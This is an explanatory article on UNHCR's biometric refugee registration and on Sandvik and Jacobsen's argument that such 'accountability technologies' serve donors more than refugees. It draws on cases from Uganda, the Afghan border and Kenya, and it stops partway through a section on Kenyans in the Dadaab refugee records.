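# Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Katja Lindskov Jacobsen on refugee biometrics and UNHCR's accountability

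## UNHCR, its accountability problem and the 2016 book

The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) is the UN agency that protects and assists refugees. Since the late 1990s it has come to manage itself by measured targets and to identify many of the people it serves by their fingerprints and irises. It has defended both changes partly as ways to become more accountable. The Scandinavian scholars Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Katja Lindskov Jacobsen have studied that defence for more than a decade. They argue that such tools serve donors more readily than refugees and expose refugees to new risks and a new kind of power.

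Sandvik is a Norwegian sociologist of law. She took a doctorate in law at Harvard in 2008 and worked at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, according to the biographical note for *UNHCR and the Struggle for Accountability*, which she and Jacobsen edited in 2016. She had already written about accountability in refugee resettlement, the transfer of selected refugees to a third country, in *On the Social Life of International Organisations* (2010). In *Ungovernable or Humanitarian Experimentation?* (2023), she and Lidén wrote about accountability in the use of generative AI in aid work.

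Jacobsen, a Danish scholar of international relations with a doctorate from Lancaster (2011), works on intervention and security at the University of Copenhagen. She is a critic of UNHCR, but the agency also consults her. In June 2023 it asked her and nine other outside experts about its policy on registration and biometrics, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Senior Researcher* (2023).

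### What UNHCR does, and why registration matters

In 2025 UNHCR aimed to protect and assist 129.4 million refugees and other displaced or stateless people, according to its *Global Report 2025* (2026). Its core task is protection, which means securing refugees' rights and safety. For example, it presses governments over asylum law. It also provides a great deal of material aid, such as cash grants and shelter, and runs camps. Where a country lacks a fair asylum system, UNHCR itself decides who counts as a refugee, and in 2025 it did so for 33,900 people in 37 countries.

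Most of this starts with registration. Abdirahman (2018), in *Identity Management Systems at UNHCR*, writes that the resulting papers help refugees get food rations and shelter in a camp, a job or state housing in many states, and some security against refoulement, the forced return of a person to a place where their life would be in danger. The link between papers and rights is older than UNHCR. In 1922 the League of Nations created a certificate for Russian refugees, later known as the Nansen passport, because people without documents could not cross borders even when there was money to move them.

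Until fairly recently, UNHCR registered refugees by hand. According to Abdirahman, its 1994 field guide recommended that staff enclose the camp, mark each person with a wristband, a token or gentian violet dye, survey the households and then issue cards. Cards get lost, sold and copied, and a clerk with a paper list has trouble telling whether someone has already registered under another name, a problem biometrics are supposed to solve.

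Governments and UNHCR had individually registered 86% of refugees and asylum-seekers across 105 countries in 2025, down from 91% a year earlier, according to UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026). Some of the rest may appear on a household or group list, which gives them a weaker basis for any claim.

### How biometric registration works

Biometric registration means recording a person's fingerprints, irises or face so that a computer can recognise them later. It begins with enrolment, when UNHCR's main tool, the Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS), takes ten fingerprints, images of both irises and a facial photograph from people aged five or older (Haberkorn, 2023, *Keeping UNHCR's Biometrics System up to date*). The photograph mostly goes on identity cards.

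In a typical fingerprint system, software picks out measurable features, such as the points where ridges end or fork, and turns them into a string of numbers called a template. Two scans of the same finger never give quite the same template, since skin dries and people press harder or softer. So the software calculates a similarity score and counts the scans as a match when the score passes a threshold. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because lowering it produces more false matches, in which one person's scan is matched to another person's template, and raising it rejects more people who are who they say they are.

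The stored template supports two kinds of comparison:

- One-to-one comparison checks a claim. A woman gives her name or shows her card, and the system compares her fresh scan with the single record under that name.
- One-to-many comparison searches. The system compares a scan with every record it holds, to find out whether this person is already there. Each extra record is another chance of a false match, so a large database needs a stricter threshold than a small one.

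UNHCR relies on searching its records to catch people who register twice. BIMS keeps these records in one central database, so an office in one country can find a person who enrolled in another. UNHCR tells its staff in *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* that registered people "can no longer be lost or registered multiple times". That claim is too strong for any system that uses a threshold to decide matches, though such a system will catch far more duplicates than a clerk with a list.

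After enrolment, a companion program called the Global Distribution Tool checks the fingerprints or irises of people collecting food and reports in real time which households have received what. A 2015 UNHCR leaflet puts the average matching time during the roll-out in Thailand at five seconds. In Jordan, refugees can use IrisGuard's separate system to pay in camp supermarkets or withdraw money from a bank's cash machines by looking into a scanner. Each transaction leaves a record that someone far from the camp can audit.

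### Accountability, and why UNHCR is a hard case

An organisation is accountable to people when it has to explain its conduct to them and they can act if the explanation is poor. Upward accountability is to those who fund or oversee the organisation, such as donor states, and downward accountability is to those it serves, here refugees. Downward accountability is harder to achieve because dissatisfied refugees usually have no alternative to UNHCR, whereas donors can stop funding it.

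Refugees cannot vote UNHCR out, although it does much that a government does. Pallis (2005), in *The Operation of UNHCR's Accountability Mechanisms*, pointed out that a refugee wronged by the state in a developed legal system has at least some remedy in administrative law, but has no equivalent when UNHCR runs the camp or decides the asylum claim.

*The 'UNFAIR' refugee agency* (Rees, Ibreck and Weslety, 2025) describes an example from Cairo, where 3,000 Sudanese refugees held a three-month sit-in outside UNHCR's office in 2005 under the words "We Live in a Country of UNHCR". The agency wrote three letters asking the Egyptian authorities to disperse them. Police broke up the sit-in on 29 December, and 29 people died by the official count, though survivors put the number far higher. In 2020 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled for the victims, and its decision mentions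 UNHCR's repeated requests to end the protest. UNHCR had not responded to the ruling when Rees and colleagues wrote. They are open about their anger and chose sites of protest, so their fieldwork does not show how refugees generally fare with UNHCR, but the letters and the ruling do not depend on their sympathies.

The pressure from donors is much stronger. Loiselle, in *UNHCR and Biometrics*, puts voluntary contributions at 85% of the agency's budget. By UNHCR's own accounts, it had $3.9 billion in 2025 for needs it budgeted at $10.6 billion. Its funding fell, and the share that donors had tied tightly to particular uses rose from 24% to 44% in a single year.

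Host states also have power over UNHCR, because it needs their permission to operate. Loiselle borrows the phrase "invited guest" to describe this position. Yet part of UNHCR's job is to tell those governments when they are breaking refugee law. Rees and colleagues note that UNHCR has faced expulsion or had to suspend services in Libya and Egypt.

Refugees do have some channels for feedback. Over 4.4 million people in 130 countries used feedback mechanisms that UNHCR supported in 2025, and in Bangladesh a digital platform handled 365,000 queries and resolved 97% of them within the agency's service standards. These are respectable numbers, but they measure volume and speed, not how often refugees get wrong decisions overturned.

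### The 2016 volume

Sandvik and Jacobsen (2016) examine this problem in *UNHCR and the Struggle for Accountability*. They ask how UNHCR pursues accountability within its network of relationships, and what would count as enough. In their view, earlier research lacked a full account of "technologies of accountability", their term for techniques that an organisation adopts or defends as ways to make itself accountable. Biometrics interests them because it has become "both the means and ends of accountability". It is a means because fingerprint checks produce figures that UNHCR can use to answer to its donors. It can also become an end, when having such a system is treated as being accountable.

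The publisher's description of the book *UNHCR and the Struggle for Accountability* lists three strands: human rights and international law, new public management, and technology. New public management means running public bodies like businesses. At UNHCR it mainly takes the form of results-based management, which means working towards fixed objectives and measuring progress with indicators. An earlier paper with almost the same title, *UNCHR and the Struggle for Accountability*, puts the strands in rough historical order. In its account, UNHCR began to call itself a human rights organisation around 1993, adopted results-based management in 1998, and later gradually moved from talking about results to talking about technology.

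Sandvik and Jacobsen then map the parties to whom UNHCR has obligations. There are six:

- beneficiaries, the refugees and others whom it serves
- host governments
- implementing partners, the organisations that deliver aid on its behalf
- donors
- the Executive Committee, made up of states that oversee its programme and budget
- the UN General Assembly, which created it

Kinchin's (2016) chapter, *UNHCR and the complexity of accountability in the global space*, provides the theory behind such a map. Kinchin argues that an international body's obligations follow from its actual relationships rather than from a general idea of what every such body owes. Obligations can therefore conflict. For instance, a host government may want a list of the refugees on its soil, while the refugees may have good reason to keep their names off it. Becoming more accountable to one party then means becoming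 less accountable to the other, and greater efficiency cannot resolve the conflict.

In *The Humanitarian Quest for Accountability*, a commentary published in May 2016, Sandvik and Jacobsen list the book's nine chapters. The editors' introduction comes first and Kinchin's chapter second. Maja Janmyr applies the law of international responsibility, the rules on when an organisation is legally responsible for its wrongful acts. Adèle Garnier studies the narratives of accountability in UNHCR's resettlement strategy, and Miriam Bradley studies UNHCR's protection of Colombians who fled within their own country. Marion Fresia and Andreas von Känel write about the officials who decide asylum claims, drawing on officers in Ankara who struggled to turn local, personal judgements into purely legal ones. Ashley Rockenbach writes about Uganda between 1959 and 1964. Sandvik covers results-based management,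 and Jacobsen covers biometrics.

Judging by their titles, only those last two are mainly about an accountability technology. The book is broader and more legal than the argument that grew out of it.

### The "cure" and the "good enough"

Sandvik and Jacobsen doubt that UNHCR has a single accountability deficit that the right remedy will remove, and the title of their introduction, "The Quest for an Accountability Cure", is a pointed reference to that idea. They observe that the earliest mentions of accountability in UNHCR's policy papers concerned money and its cost-effective use, and that critical gaps remain in the agency's accountability to refugees even though it believes it has put them at the centre. They also hold that the remedies have effects of their own. They see results-based management and rights-based approaches as forms of humanitarian governance, ways of ruling people as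 well as answering to them.

The critics' word "cure" is somewhat unfair, because officials can think a fingerprint scanner useful without thinking it a cure. UNHCR concedes in its own case for biometrics, published in the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*, that holding such data brings "a huge responsibility". The criticism has to rest on what UNHCR fails to do once the scanners are in place.

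In their May 2016 commentary, Sandvik and Jacobsen call the search for "good enough accountability" an existential challenge for UNHCR and for humanitarian work. Aid organisations step in where states cannot or will not protect people. They are unelected and have few legal duties to the communities they work for, and their accountability schemes favour donors, as many humanitarians themselves complain.

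The commentary's example is Europe's refugee crisis. Critics had accused UNHCR under António Guterres, who wanted to become UN Secretary-General, of being too soft on European governments. His successor, Filippo Grandi, criticised border closures in February 2016, and in March the agency distanced itself from the deal under which Turkey would take back people who had crossed to Greece. It then stopped providing transport to detention sites on the Greek islands. UNHCR was holding states to account, which is also part of what it owes refugees, but no indicator of efficient delivery would measure this.

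Sandvik and Jacobsen do not define "good enough" in the commentary. They record deep disagreement over what it would look like, how to get there and what donors and agencies would pay for it. Asking what would be good enough is useful because it rules out both perfection and complacency, but the phrase does not yet set a standard, so anyone who wants to say that UNHCR falls short has to supply one.

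### How far biometrics have spread

UNHCR first used biometrics in 2002, on Afghans returning home from Pakistan. According to Haberkorn, it piloted BIMS in 2013 and made it the main system in 2015, about a year before the book came out. In 2018 biometric registration was running in 62 countries, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR update shows progress toward biometric refugee registration commitment*. UNHCR had promised 75 by 2020 under the Grand Bargain, an agreement between large donors and aid agencies. Biometric Update's *UN biometrics program for refugees spreads through Africa and into Asia* reported 69 operations for 2019.

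The University of Copenhagen gives 79 operations as the figure UNHCR reported in 2022, but it probably dates from a year or so earlier, because the agency used the same number in its text for the Biometrics Institute, where the newest population data are from the end of 2020. In August 2023 Haberkorn wrote of more than 90 country operations. In July 2026 Sam Jefferies, UNHCR's head of biometrics, spoke of over 95 countries with BIMS, IrisGuard or both, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances*.

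These are all counts of places, so a country where UNHCR scans a few thousand people adds as much to the total as one where it scans a million. The figures for people are messier. At the end of 2021, UNHCR's registration platform held records of 21.7 million people, almost half of them with biometric records, according to UNHCR's *Global Report 2021*. During 2022 the agency enrolled 4.1 million people biometrically but registered only 3.1 million, according to its *Global Report 2022* (2023). The difference would make sense if staff were also scanning people who had registered earlier.

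Haberkorn counted almost 12 million BIMS records in August 2023. Loiselle gives 15.7 million people in BIMS at the end of that year, up from 8.8 million in 2019. BIMS would have had to add nearly four million people in five months, almost as many as were enrolled in all of 2022, so the larger figure may well include records from IrisGuard. The total had grown since 2019 by more than a third on Haberkorn's count and by more than three-quarters on Loiselle's. BIMS still leaves out some of the people UNHCR assists, including children under five, so the University of Copenhagen's statement that UNHCR now takes biometrics from all of them cannot be literally true.

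Funding shortfalls have since cut UNHCR's registration capacity by almost half, according to the agency. It supported the individual registration of 1.9 million people in 2025, down from 2.7 million in 2024. Biometric Update reports that Jefferies's response is to move more of the work online, and that UNHCR plans to add face recognition so that families can periodically confirm their identity remotely, with fewer staff to meet them.

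## How management systems and biometrics came to count as accountability

The 2016 book covered results-based management and biometrics in separate chapters. Its editors, Lindskov Jacobsen and Sandvik, brought them into one argument in *UNHCR and the pursuit of international protection* (2018) and added a third tool, cash assistance, which gives refugees money or vouchers instead of goods. They call all three "accountability technologies" and dispute the assumption that such tools produce a seamless accountability that serves donors' requests and refugees' needs equally. They go further and argue that when UNHCR treats a technique as the solution to its accountability problem, the technique changes what people take protection to mean, and parts of protection get overlooked.

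The Centre for Military Studies' *New article examines the techno-bureaucratic practices within the humanitarian sector* describes the setting as a deep political struggle over what it means to be accountable to the 1951 Refugee Convention, the treaty that defines a refugee and sets out what states owe refugees. Lindskov Jacobsen and Sandvik argue that the three tools have shaped the idea of protection individually, in sequence and in combination.

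### Legibility, quantification and co-production

Legibility, one of the three concepts the article starts from, is the ease with which an administration can find, sort and compare people its officials have never met. The political scientist James C. Scott made the term familiar by describing how states used surnames, maps and censuses to tax and conscript their subjects. A refugee's neighbours may all know her by name while staff at UNHCR's headquarters in Geneva don't know she exists. The wristbands and violet dye of the 1994 field guide made her legible briefly and in one camp, whereas a fingerprint record can make her legible for years and from another continent. UNHCR was aiming to have all refugee data in one central registry by the end of 2019, according to *The biometric assemblage* (Madianou, 2019).

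Quantification means turning things into numbers that can be added up and compared. Biometric Update's *UNHCR reaches 7.2M biometric records but critics express concern* reports that Andrew Harper, a UNHCR director, told a committee of member states that the agency held 7.2 million biometric records at the end of 2018. Donors can compare that figure with the previous year's. But every record adds one to the total, whether or not it has helped its owner, for example by getting them rations.

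In studies of science and technology, co-production means that a tool and the problem it solves shape each other. Suppose food runs out before everyone in the queue has been served. The agency may have sent too little, a contractor may have stolen some, or some families may have collected twice. An office with fingerprint scanners can detect double collection, so it measures that, reports on it and asks for better scanners. After a few years, people use "the food problem" to mean double collection. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, which makes the idea plausible. But the idea is hard to test, because double collection may really have been the main problem all along.

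### What each tool shows and what it leaves out

UNHCR first adopted results-based management. In 2002, four years later, it began a Standards and Indicators Initiative to supply the measurements, according to *UNCHR and the Struggle for Accountability*. That paper compares results-based with rights-based practice and treats them as different, sometimes contradictory, ways of structuring information. Sandvik (2016) returned to this comparison in her chapter in the edited volume, *How accountability technologies shape international protection*.

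The standards of results and rights can conflict. Suppose an office aims to decide 90% of asylum claims within six months and decides 92% in time. It has succeeded by the standard of results. But by the standard of rights, every applicant is entitled to a fair decision. If the office wrongly refuses a man and the police deport him, the other applicants' prompt decisions do not make up for it.

UNHCR's targets do include protection. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which audits and evaluates UN bodies, set out the agency's six groups of objectives in its *Evaluation of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees* (2017). They include a favourable protection environment and security from violence and exploitation, but these are hard to measure. When a UNHCR lawyer persuades a border commander not to send forty people back, few indicators can record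 the returns that were prevented.

The measurements also fell short of the auditors' own standards. OIOS had been criticising UNHCR's monitoring data as inadequate since 2007. Its *Internal audit in the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2019) reported that field operations still did not systematically follow the monitoring rules and critically needed help to monitor their impact. Even donors could not fully rely on the figures after two decades of management by results.

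Biometrics can confirm that the person at the counter is the one who enrolled, but they can't show whether she has a well-founded fear of persecution, which the Refugee Convention's definition of a refugee requires. In her chapter in the 2016 volume, Jacobsen examines how biometric registration may affect both upward and downward accountability, and she questions UNHCR's expectation that the technology will improve accountability. Her central point is that biometrics can create a new accountability problem, because UNHCR must also answer for how it stores and uses refugees' biometric data.

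Cash assistance is even easier to track, since the agency can see how much it sent, when and to whom, but the tracking tends to stop there. In the 2019 audit report on UNHCR's cash programmes in the Syrian emergency, the auditors found that the criteria for choosing recipients were suitable and that financial controls were in place, except in Iraq, where controls over payments needed strengthening. UNHCR still needed to carry out comprehensive monitoring after distribution to learn how the money affected people. Even well-tracked cash also cannot buy legal residence or safety from deportation.

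In a conference paper of the same title, Sandvik and Lindskov Jacobsen consider a "potential" shift from a legal framework of protection to a social one based on data and "proxy-means testing". A proxy-means test, used here to decide who gets cash, estimates how poor a household is from traits that are easy to observe, such as its size or the state of its housing. Whether a person is a refugee is a legal question, and the answer should not depend on UNHCR's budget. But an agency short of money can move the cut-off for which households score as poor enough. UNHCR can assess both refugee status and poverty, and handing out scarce cash without any test of need would be hard to defend. Sandvik and Lindskov Jacobsen warn that assessing poverty could crowd out the legal question.

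The tools also reinforce one another. Registration gives a household a number, the fingerprint ties a person to that number, the payment goes to that number, and the management system reports the payment as an achieved result. Anyone who isn't registered is likely to be left out of every later step.

### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out in five steps. The numbering and wording are a reconstruction, not Lindskov Jacobsen and Sandvik's own.

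1. UNHCR owes answers both to its donors and to refugees.
2. Results-based management, biometrics and cash systems produce counts of people, transactions and targets met.
3. Donors ask questions that such counts can settle, such as how many people their money reached.
4. What UNHCR counts gradually comes to define what it means by protection.
5. So a gain in upward accountability is no evidence of a gain in downward accountability.

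The first premise is a claim about obligation that hardly anyone at UNHCR would deny. The next three are empirical. The second premise is plainly true, although the auditors' complaints show that the counts may be bad. The third is true of many of the questions donors ask.

The fourth premise is the most interesting but has the least support. Establishing it would require evidence that money, staff or attention moved away from work that is hard to count, and that the counting caused the move. Host governments' hostility or a fall in funding could produce the same pattern. There is also evidence against the premise. UNHCR was still publicly criticising European border closures in 2016, long after it had begun to manage by results. Among auditors, at least, attention to protection did not fall. In the year to June 2019, 94% of OIOS's field audits covered at least one area of protection, up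 from 69% a year earlier.

The conclusion can still hold without the fourth premise if we replace it with one that is easier to defend, which is that refugees need something that counts do not give them. A refugee whom UNHCR has removed from a food list needs a reason and a way to challenge the decision, and an accurate total provides neither. But "no evidence" is a little too strong, because accurate records can help an honest official correct a mistake, so better data may slightly raise the chance that refugees get a proper answer.

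### The case for biometrics

Defenders of biometrics can reply that the argument undervalues good administration. If one family collects food twice from a fixed supply, another may go without. Refugees therefore also have an interest in preventing fraud, even if donors are the ones who demand it.

Reliable registration also brings documents. OIOS concluded in 2017 that registration had often been essential for refugees to receive aid, protection or a lasting solution, and that people faced a greater risk of human rights violations where registration fell short. Harper reported that UNHCR and its partners had cut the share of Syrian refugee children in the region without documents from about 35% in 2012 to under 2% in 2018. Although this is a count, a child at risk of statelessness has more at stake in it than any donor. But it supports registration in general rather than biometrics in particular,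 since a birth certificate does not require a fingerprint.

Uganda offers a harder test, because there a biometric exercise revealed that the official number of refugees was far too high.

### Uganda's 2018 verification

Uganda's Office of the Prime Minister registers the country's refugees, while UN agencies and charities provide most of the aid. As South Sudanese fled into the country from mid-2016, funding for refugee work there rose from $134 million in 2015 to $347 million in 2017, according to EPRC, a Ugandan research institute. The Associated Press (2018) pointed out that officials in such a system can over-count refugees to bring in more money and pocket the difference.

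People reported problems with the refugee figures well before any machine detected them. Aid workers complained about inflated figures for more than a year. Late in 2017 a whistleblower accused officials in the Prime Minister's office, according to New Vision's *We are not suspecting Uganda on refugee numbers, says UN* (2018). OIOS auditors later found that the office had denied UNHCR access to the registration data for almost three years, and that UNHCR had been "fully aware" of the main weaknesses "at all levels and for a number of years", as quoted in the Ugandan newspaper The Observer. UNHCR had meanwhile paid the government $14.6 million for the registration platform, and then added $11 million for a new biometric system, according to The EastAfrican's *UN audit unearths more rot in Uganda refugee program*.

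From March to October 2018, more than 400 staff worked through the settlements and Kampala, checking who was there and enrolling them biometrically. In November, UNHCR (2018) and the Ugandan government published these preliminary results:

| | People |
|---|---|
| Registered on 1 March 2018 | 1,444,856 |
| Verified as present | 1,092,213 |
| **Difference** | **352,643** |
| Whereabouts unknown, according to relatives | 158,533 |
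| Returned home, according to relatives | 34,174 |
| Registered more than once | 9,481 |
| Reported dead | 3,931 |
| Ugandan nationals | 1,489 |
| Other closed records | 47,882 |
| Unaccounted for | 97,153 |

The figures in the last two rows are calculated by subtraction. The statement doesn't explain the 47,882 other closed records. It gives the number of refugees confirmed in towns instead, so those records may reflect a cut in the urban figure.

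The register had shrunk by 24%, and by much more in some places. In the Imvepi settlement, staff verified 53,856 of 127,325 people, according to the Daily Monitor. This large correction was useful for planning food deliveries.

The exercise did not establish how much of the gap was fraud. Proven duplicates make up under 3% of it. Some refugees had gone home, and information from South Sudan suggested that about 80,000 people might have returned in the preceding months. Refugees in towns received no aid, so they had little reason to turn up. UNHCR and the government conceded that those whose whereabouts were unknown might have left, moved or never existed. Press accounts nonetheless described the gap as 300,000 "ghost refugees".

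It is also unclear how much of the correction needed biometrics. Staff turned away some 35,000 people who had already been verified elsewhere or were impersonating someone. A simple head count might have missed many of them, which would have made the total about 3% too high. Most of the correction seems to have come from asking everyone to appear in person. The biometric system is more useful afterwards, because staff now check each person who collects food against the biometric data (UNHCR 2018), which should make the register harder to inflate again.

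The system still took no fingerprints from children under five, and UNHCR and the government acknowledged that families could have registered the same child repeatedly. Children aged 3 to 12 made up 40% of the absentees whom relatives reported. In 2022, UN agencies found more than 6,000 false identities in three settlements, mostly disguised as new births, according to a New Humanitarian report republished by The Observer. Aid officials described a common scheme in which refugees bribed low-level registration staff to list extra household members.

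A UNHCR spokesman presented the discovery as a sign of progress since 2018, and the far smaller number partly supports this. An aid official said a technical glitch had led to the discovery by luck, which UNHCR denied. The episode also illustrates co-production. Refugee agencies in Uganda raised less than half the money they sought that year, and food rations fell. A family that pays a bribe for an extra ration is committing fraud and may also be hungry, but better registration can solve only the problem of fraud.

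### Who got an answer

At the launch of Uganda's biometric refugee verification, a speaker said the government was "proving to the international community that we are delivering accountably", according to *Launch of the Countrywide Biometric Refugee Verification Exercise in Uganda*. He added that the verification would help get food to the right people.

Even the donors received only a partial explanation. Kristof Titeca, a development scholar at the University of Antwerp, studied the aftermath for several years and summarised his findings in *Who paid the price for Uganda’s refugee fraud scandal (and who didn’t)?*, published in The African Mirror. Ugandan courts had sentenced four people, none of them senior, and the case files he saw did not specifically mention inflated refugee numbers. UNHCR dismissed its former country representative and several others but would not tell him why. Four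 diplomats from donor countries told him that UNHCR's briefings were vague and that accountability was insufficient or absent.

This complicates the third premise. Donors could learn from the verification how many refugees there were, but not who had inflated the register or why UNHCR had tolerated it for so long. Titeca's explanation is that Uganda keeps its borders open when many countries do not, and neither UNHCR nor the donors wanted to endanger that.

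Refugees did gain one new channel for complaints, an inter-agency call centre that UNHCR (2018) listed alongside the biometric verification in its response to the audit. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, callers can report corruption or abuse anonymously, but such mechanisms do not always bring clear benefits. In 2021 and 2022, the most common misconduct complaints concerned registration, with 250 complaints. The call centre is a better candidate for downward accountability than the scanners because refugees choose what to raise. Whether it works depends on how many of those 250 complaints led to a changed decision.

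### How much evidence there is

Uganda is a single case, and systematic evidence is thin. Tsui, Perosa and Singler (2023) reviewed the field in *Biometrics in the Humanitarian Sector* for The Engine Room, a non-profit that works on technology and social justice. They found that much of the motivation for using biometrics comes from claims that it removes duplicates and controls fraud and corruption, but that there is "limited evidence demonstrating a clear, positive benefit". The Engine Room and Oxfam had questioned the same claims in 2018, and they remained unsettled after five years of wider use.

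Biometrics may still help despite the limited evidence, and Uganda's 35,000 rejected attempts are some sign that they do. To make the comparison that is missing, UNHCR could measure losses of food and cash before and after it introduces scanners, in camps that get them early and similar camps that get them late. It would also have to count the people the system wrongly turns away and find out whether any savings reached refugees.

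Donors have not made careful use of biometrics a condition of their support. Tsui and colleagues found that influential governments and large aid organisations had encouraged biometrics through funding requirements, investment and research. Their interviewees said this push had mostly come without matching investment in responsible use.

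## Harm when biometrics fail and harm when they work

A refugee may go home hungry if the fingerprint scanner at a food distribution point breaks down. Even when the scanner works and she gets her food, an official may later use the record of her fingerprints against her. In *Do no harm*, Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald (2017) base their account of biometrics on this distinction between the risks of a technology's failure and the risks of its success. They observe that earlier writers had concentrated on failure.

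### Humanitarian experimentation

The article defines experimentation as a structured process for testing whether a new product or approach works. Using a proven vaccine in a war zone is risky but not experimental, because only the setting is uncertain. Humanitarian experimentation means using untested methods on people in emergencies, often described as innovation. Both the method and the setting are then uncertain, and each uncertainty makes the other worse.

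In a shorter version for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the three authors argue that by calling a tool "innovative", agencies can avoid admitting that it is untested and sidestep the laws on human trials. A drug trial has consent forms, people who count the bad outcomes and someone with the power to stop it. The authors object mainly to the lack of these safeguards when aid agencies experiment, and less to the experiments themselves.

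They also point to a colonial precedent. British administrators in Bengal took fingerprints to make sure that only certified pensioners drew a pension, and that each drew it only once. More than a century later, UNHCR used its first iris scanners for almost the same purpose.

The article sorts the possible harms into three classes:

- Distribution of harm concerns who bears the risk. Refugees may have to accept a tool that nobody would try out on citizens of a rich country, and some refugees will suffer more from its faults than others.
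- Resource scarcity concerns what an agency gives up. Money and staff that go into an unproven system are not available for food or doctors.
- Legal liability and reputational damage fall on the aid organisation, which may break the law or lose the trust it needs to operate.

The first class matters most for biometrics. The second is less persuasive, at least in Kenya, where UNHCR and the World Food Programme (WFP) spent $5.1 million on fingerprint checks for food collection and reported savings of $1.5 million a month, according to Lepapa (2026) in *Project Profile*. If those figures are right, the system paid for itself within four months. But the agencies did not answer Lepapa's questions about how much they had been losing before the checks.

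### Iris scans on the Afghan border

Jacobsen's main case of experimentation is UNHCR's first use of biometrics, on Afghans going home from Pakistan. According to UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002), each returnee received between $5 and $30 for travel, a kit of household goods and some wheat flour. Some people, whom UNHCR called "recyclers", came back to collect again. By October 2002 UNHCR staff had turned away more than 396,000 false claimants by interviewing people, examining family photographs and trying to remember faces.

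At the end of September 2002, UNHCR began testing iris scanners at a centre near Peshawar. A camera photographed the iris in near-infrared light, and a server compared the resulting code with every code already stored. If no stored code matched, the system stored the new one and staff cleared the person for aid. If one did, the system raised an alarm and displayed the number it had issued at the earlier enrolment, according to IT World Canada. Staff then refused the claim.

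The scan was compulsory. UNHCR first applied it to people over 16, then to those over 12. From July 2003 it also scanned children from the age of six, because adults had been taking the same children through repeatedly. Scanning helped some of those children. In the first week, staff caught a woman who admitted that her husband had sent her and their five children through eight times. She hoped he would now give up.

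The software reported a match when two iris images were similar enough. Staff inferred from this that both images came from one person, and that this person had already received the money. In *Political Violence and Humanitarian Technology*, a summary of her 2015 article on the programme, Jacobsen explains that if the first inference is wrong, a refugee who has never received anything loses her assistance because the system matched her with someone who had.

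UNHCR's staff did not expect such errors. In 2002 one of them, Rifaat Tajik, said, "How can they argue now, the machine can't make a mistake." UNHCR's *Iris testing of returning Afghans passes 200,000 mark* (2003) reported that the technology had "performed flawlessly". The technology had checked about 202,000 people, and staff had refused about 1,000 of them.

Those numbers cannot show that the system worked "flawlessly". Any false match would be among the 1,000 refusals, where it would look like a cheat the system had caught. To tell them apart, UNHCR would have had to investigate refusals by some other means. It did so on the first day of the test, when further checks confirmed that two people who had matched had received aid earlier that year.

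Still, the scanner should be compared with the interviewers, who had been turning away about a fifth of all claims and must have got some of them wrong. Tajik said that people used to complain of unfair treatment and that "you could really doubt your own judgement". The scanner may well have made fewer mistakes, but a refugee could at least argue with an interviewer.

### The arithmetic of a false match

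An invented example shows how fast the risk grows with the size of the database. Say the software makes one false match per million independent comparisons. The chance that a search of *N* records produces at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*

The chance of a false match for an honest newcomer is about 1% with 10,000 records, nearly 10% with 100,000, and about 63% with a million, so at that size the system would wrongly flag most honest newcomers.

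The Afghan system was much better than that. If it compared each newcomer with everyone enrolled earlier, it made roughly 20 billion comparisons in its first year. Even if all 1,000 refusals had been mistakes, the rate would have been one false match in 20 million comparisons.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of people. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the true rate was one false match per billion comparisons. The system would have produced about 20 false matches in the first year, too few for anyone to notice. By the time the database held four million records, the system would have made about eight trillion comparisons and produced some 8,000 false matches.

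Lepapa cites Madianou's estimate that the system might have wrongly denied at least 11,800 claimants. The figure cannot describe the first year, when UNHCR refused only about 1,000 people in all. It is possible over the programme's whole life if about 1.5 in every billion comparisons produced a false match. UNHCR's reports from 2002 and 2003 give no error rate, so the figure is an estimate of possible wrongful denials rather than a count of refugees who lost their grants.

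### Records without names

UNHCR stored the early scans as codes, without names, to protect privacy. According to its 2003 report, the code had no link to the refugee's name, age, destination "or anything else about the refugee". UNHCR reasoned that people could use such a code only to detect repeat claims.

Jacobsen and Steinacker (2021) write in *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* that the drawback took about fifteen years to come to light. Karl Steinacker had been in charge of registration and biometrics at UNHCR for several years. He and Jacobsen explain that a returnee whom the system wrongly matched could not prove the mistake, because nobody could find out whose iris was in the database. UNHCR staff could not overturn the result either.

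An anonymous record exposes people less, but it also makes a wrong match harder to contest. Suppose a woman of twenty is matched to the record of a man of sixty. A clerk can see the error in seconds if the record includes his name and photograph, but has nothing to compare her with if it is only a code and an enrolment number.

The protection was also incomplete. Anyone with the database, a compatible scanner and the person present could have learned that the person had once enrolled for UNHCR's help. UNHCR could have reduced the drawback without collecting names, for example by paying returnees who matched but convinced an experienced interviewer that the match was wrong. The grant was at most $30 plus goods, so a few wrong payments would have cost little.

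UNHCR never used the design anywhere else. Its later systems link each image to a person, which lets staff check a doubtful match but also lets them find out much more about the people in the database.

### Breakdowns in Kenya and Malawi

Most of the failures that *Do no harm* reports are more mundane than a false match. "Intermittent network failure" delayed, disrupted or cancelled food distributions in Kenya's refugee camps, according to a 2014 joint assessment by WFP and UNHCR. Other faults there left refugees marked "inactivated" or "pending", which delayed their assistance. UNHCR also met "logistical and technical challenges" while testing the latest version of its system in Malawi, but the article gives no further detail, so that case shows little about harm.

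Lepapa adds the account of a former WFP employee, who said that scanners sometimes failed to read fingers that were dirty, wet or damaged by manual work. Staff would then try the iris. This harm falls unequally, since a builder is more likely to have trouble than a clerk, but the iris scan was a decent remedy. A network failure needs a fallback too, and a printed list would probably be enough.

### Kenyans in the refugee records

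Harm is harder to repair when biometrics work than when they fail, as a long dispute around the Dadaab camps in north-eastern Kenya illustrates. During severe droughts, many Kenyan citizens of Somali ethnicity went to the camps and registered as refugees to get food. Human Rights Watch (2025) puts their number at about 40,000, including children brought by adults. Of the 16 people it interviewed, two had been under three years old at the time, and four had stayed for only a few days or hours.

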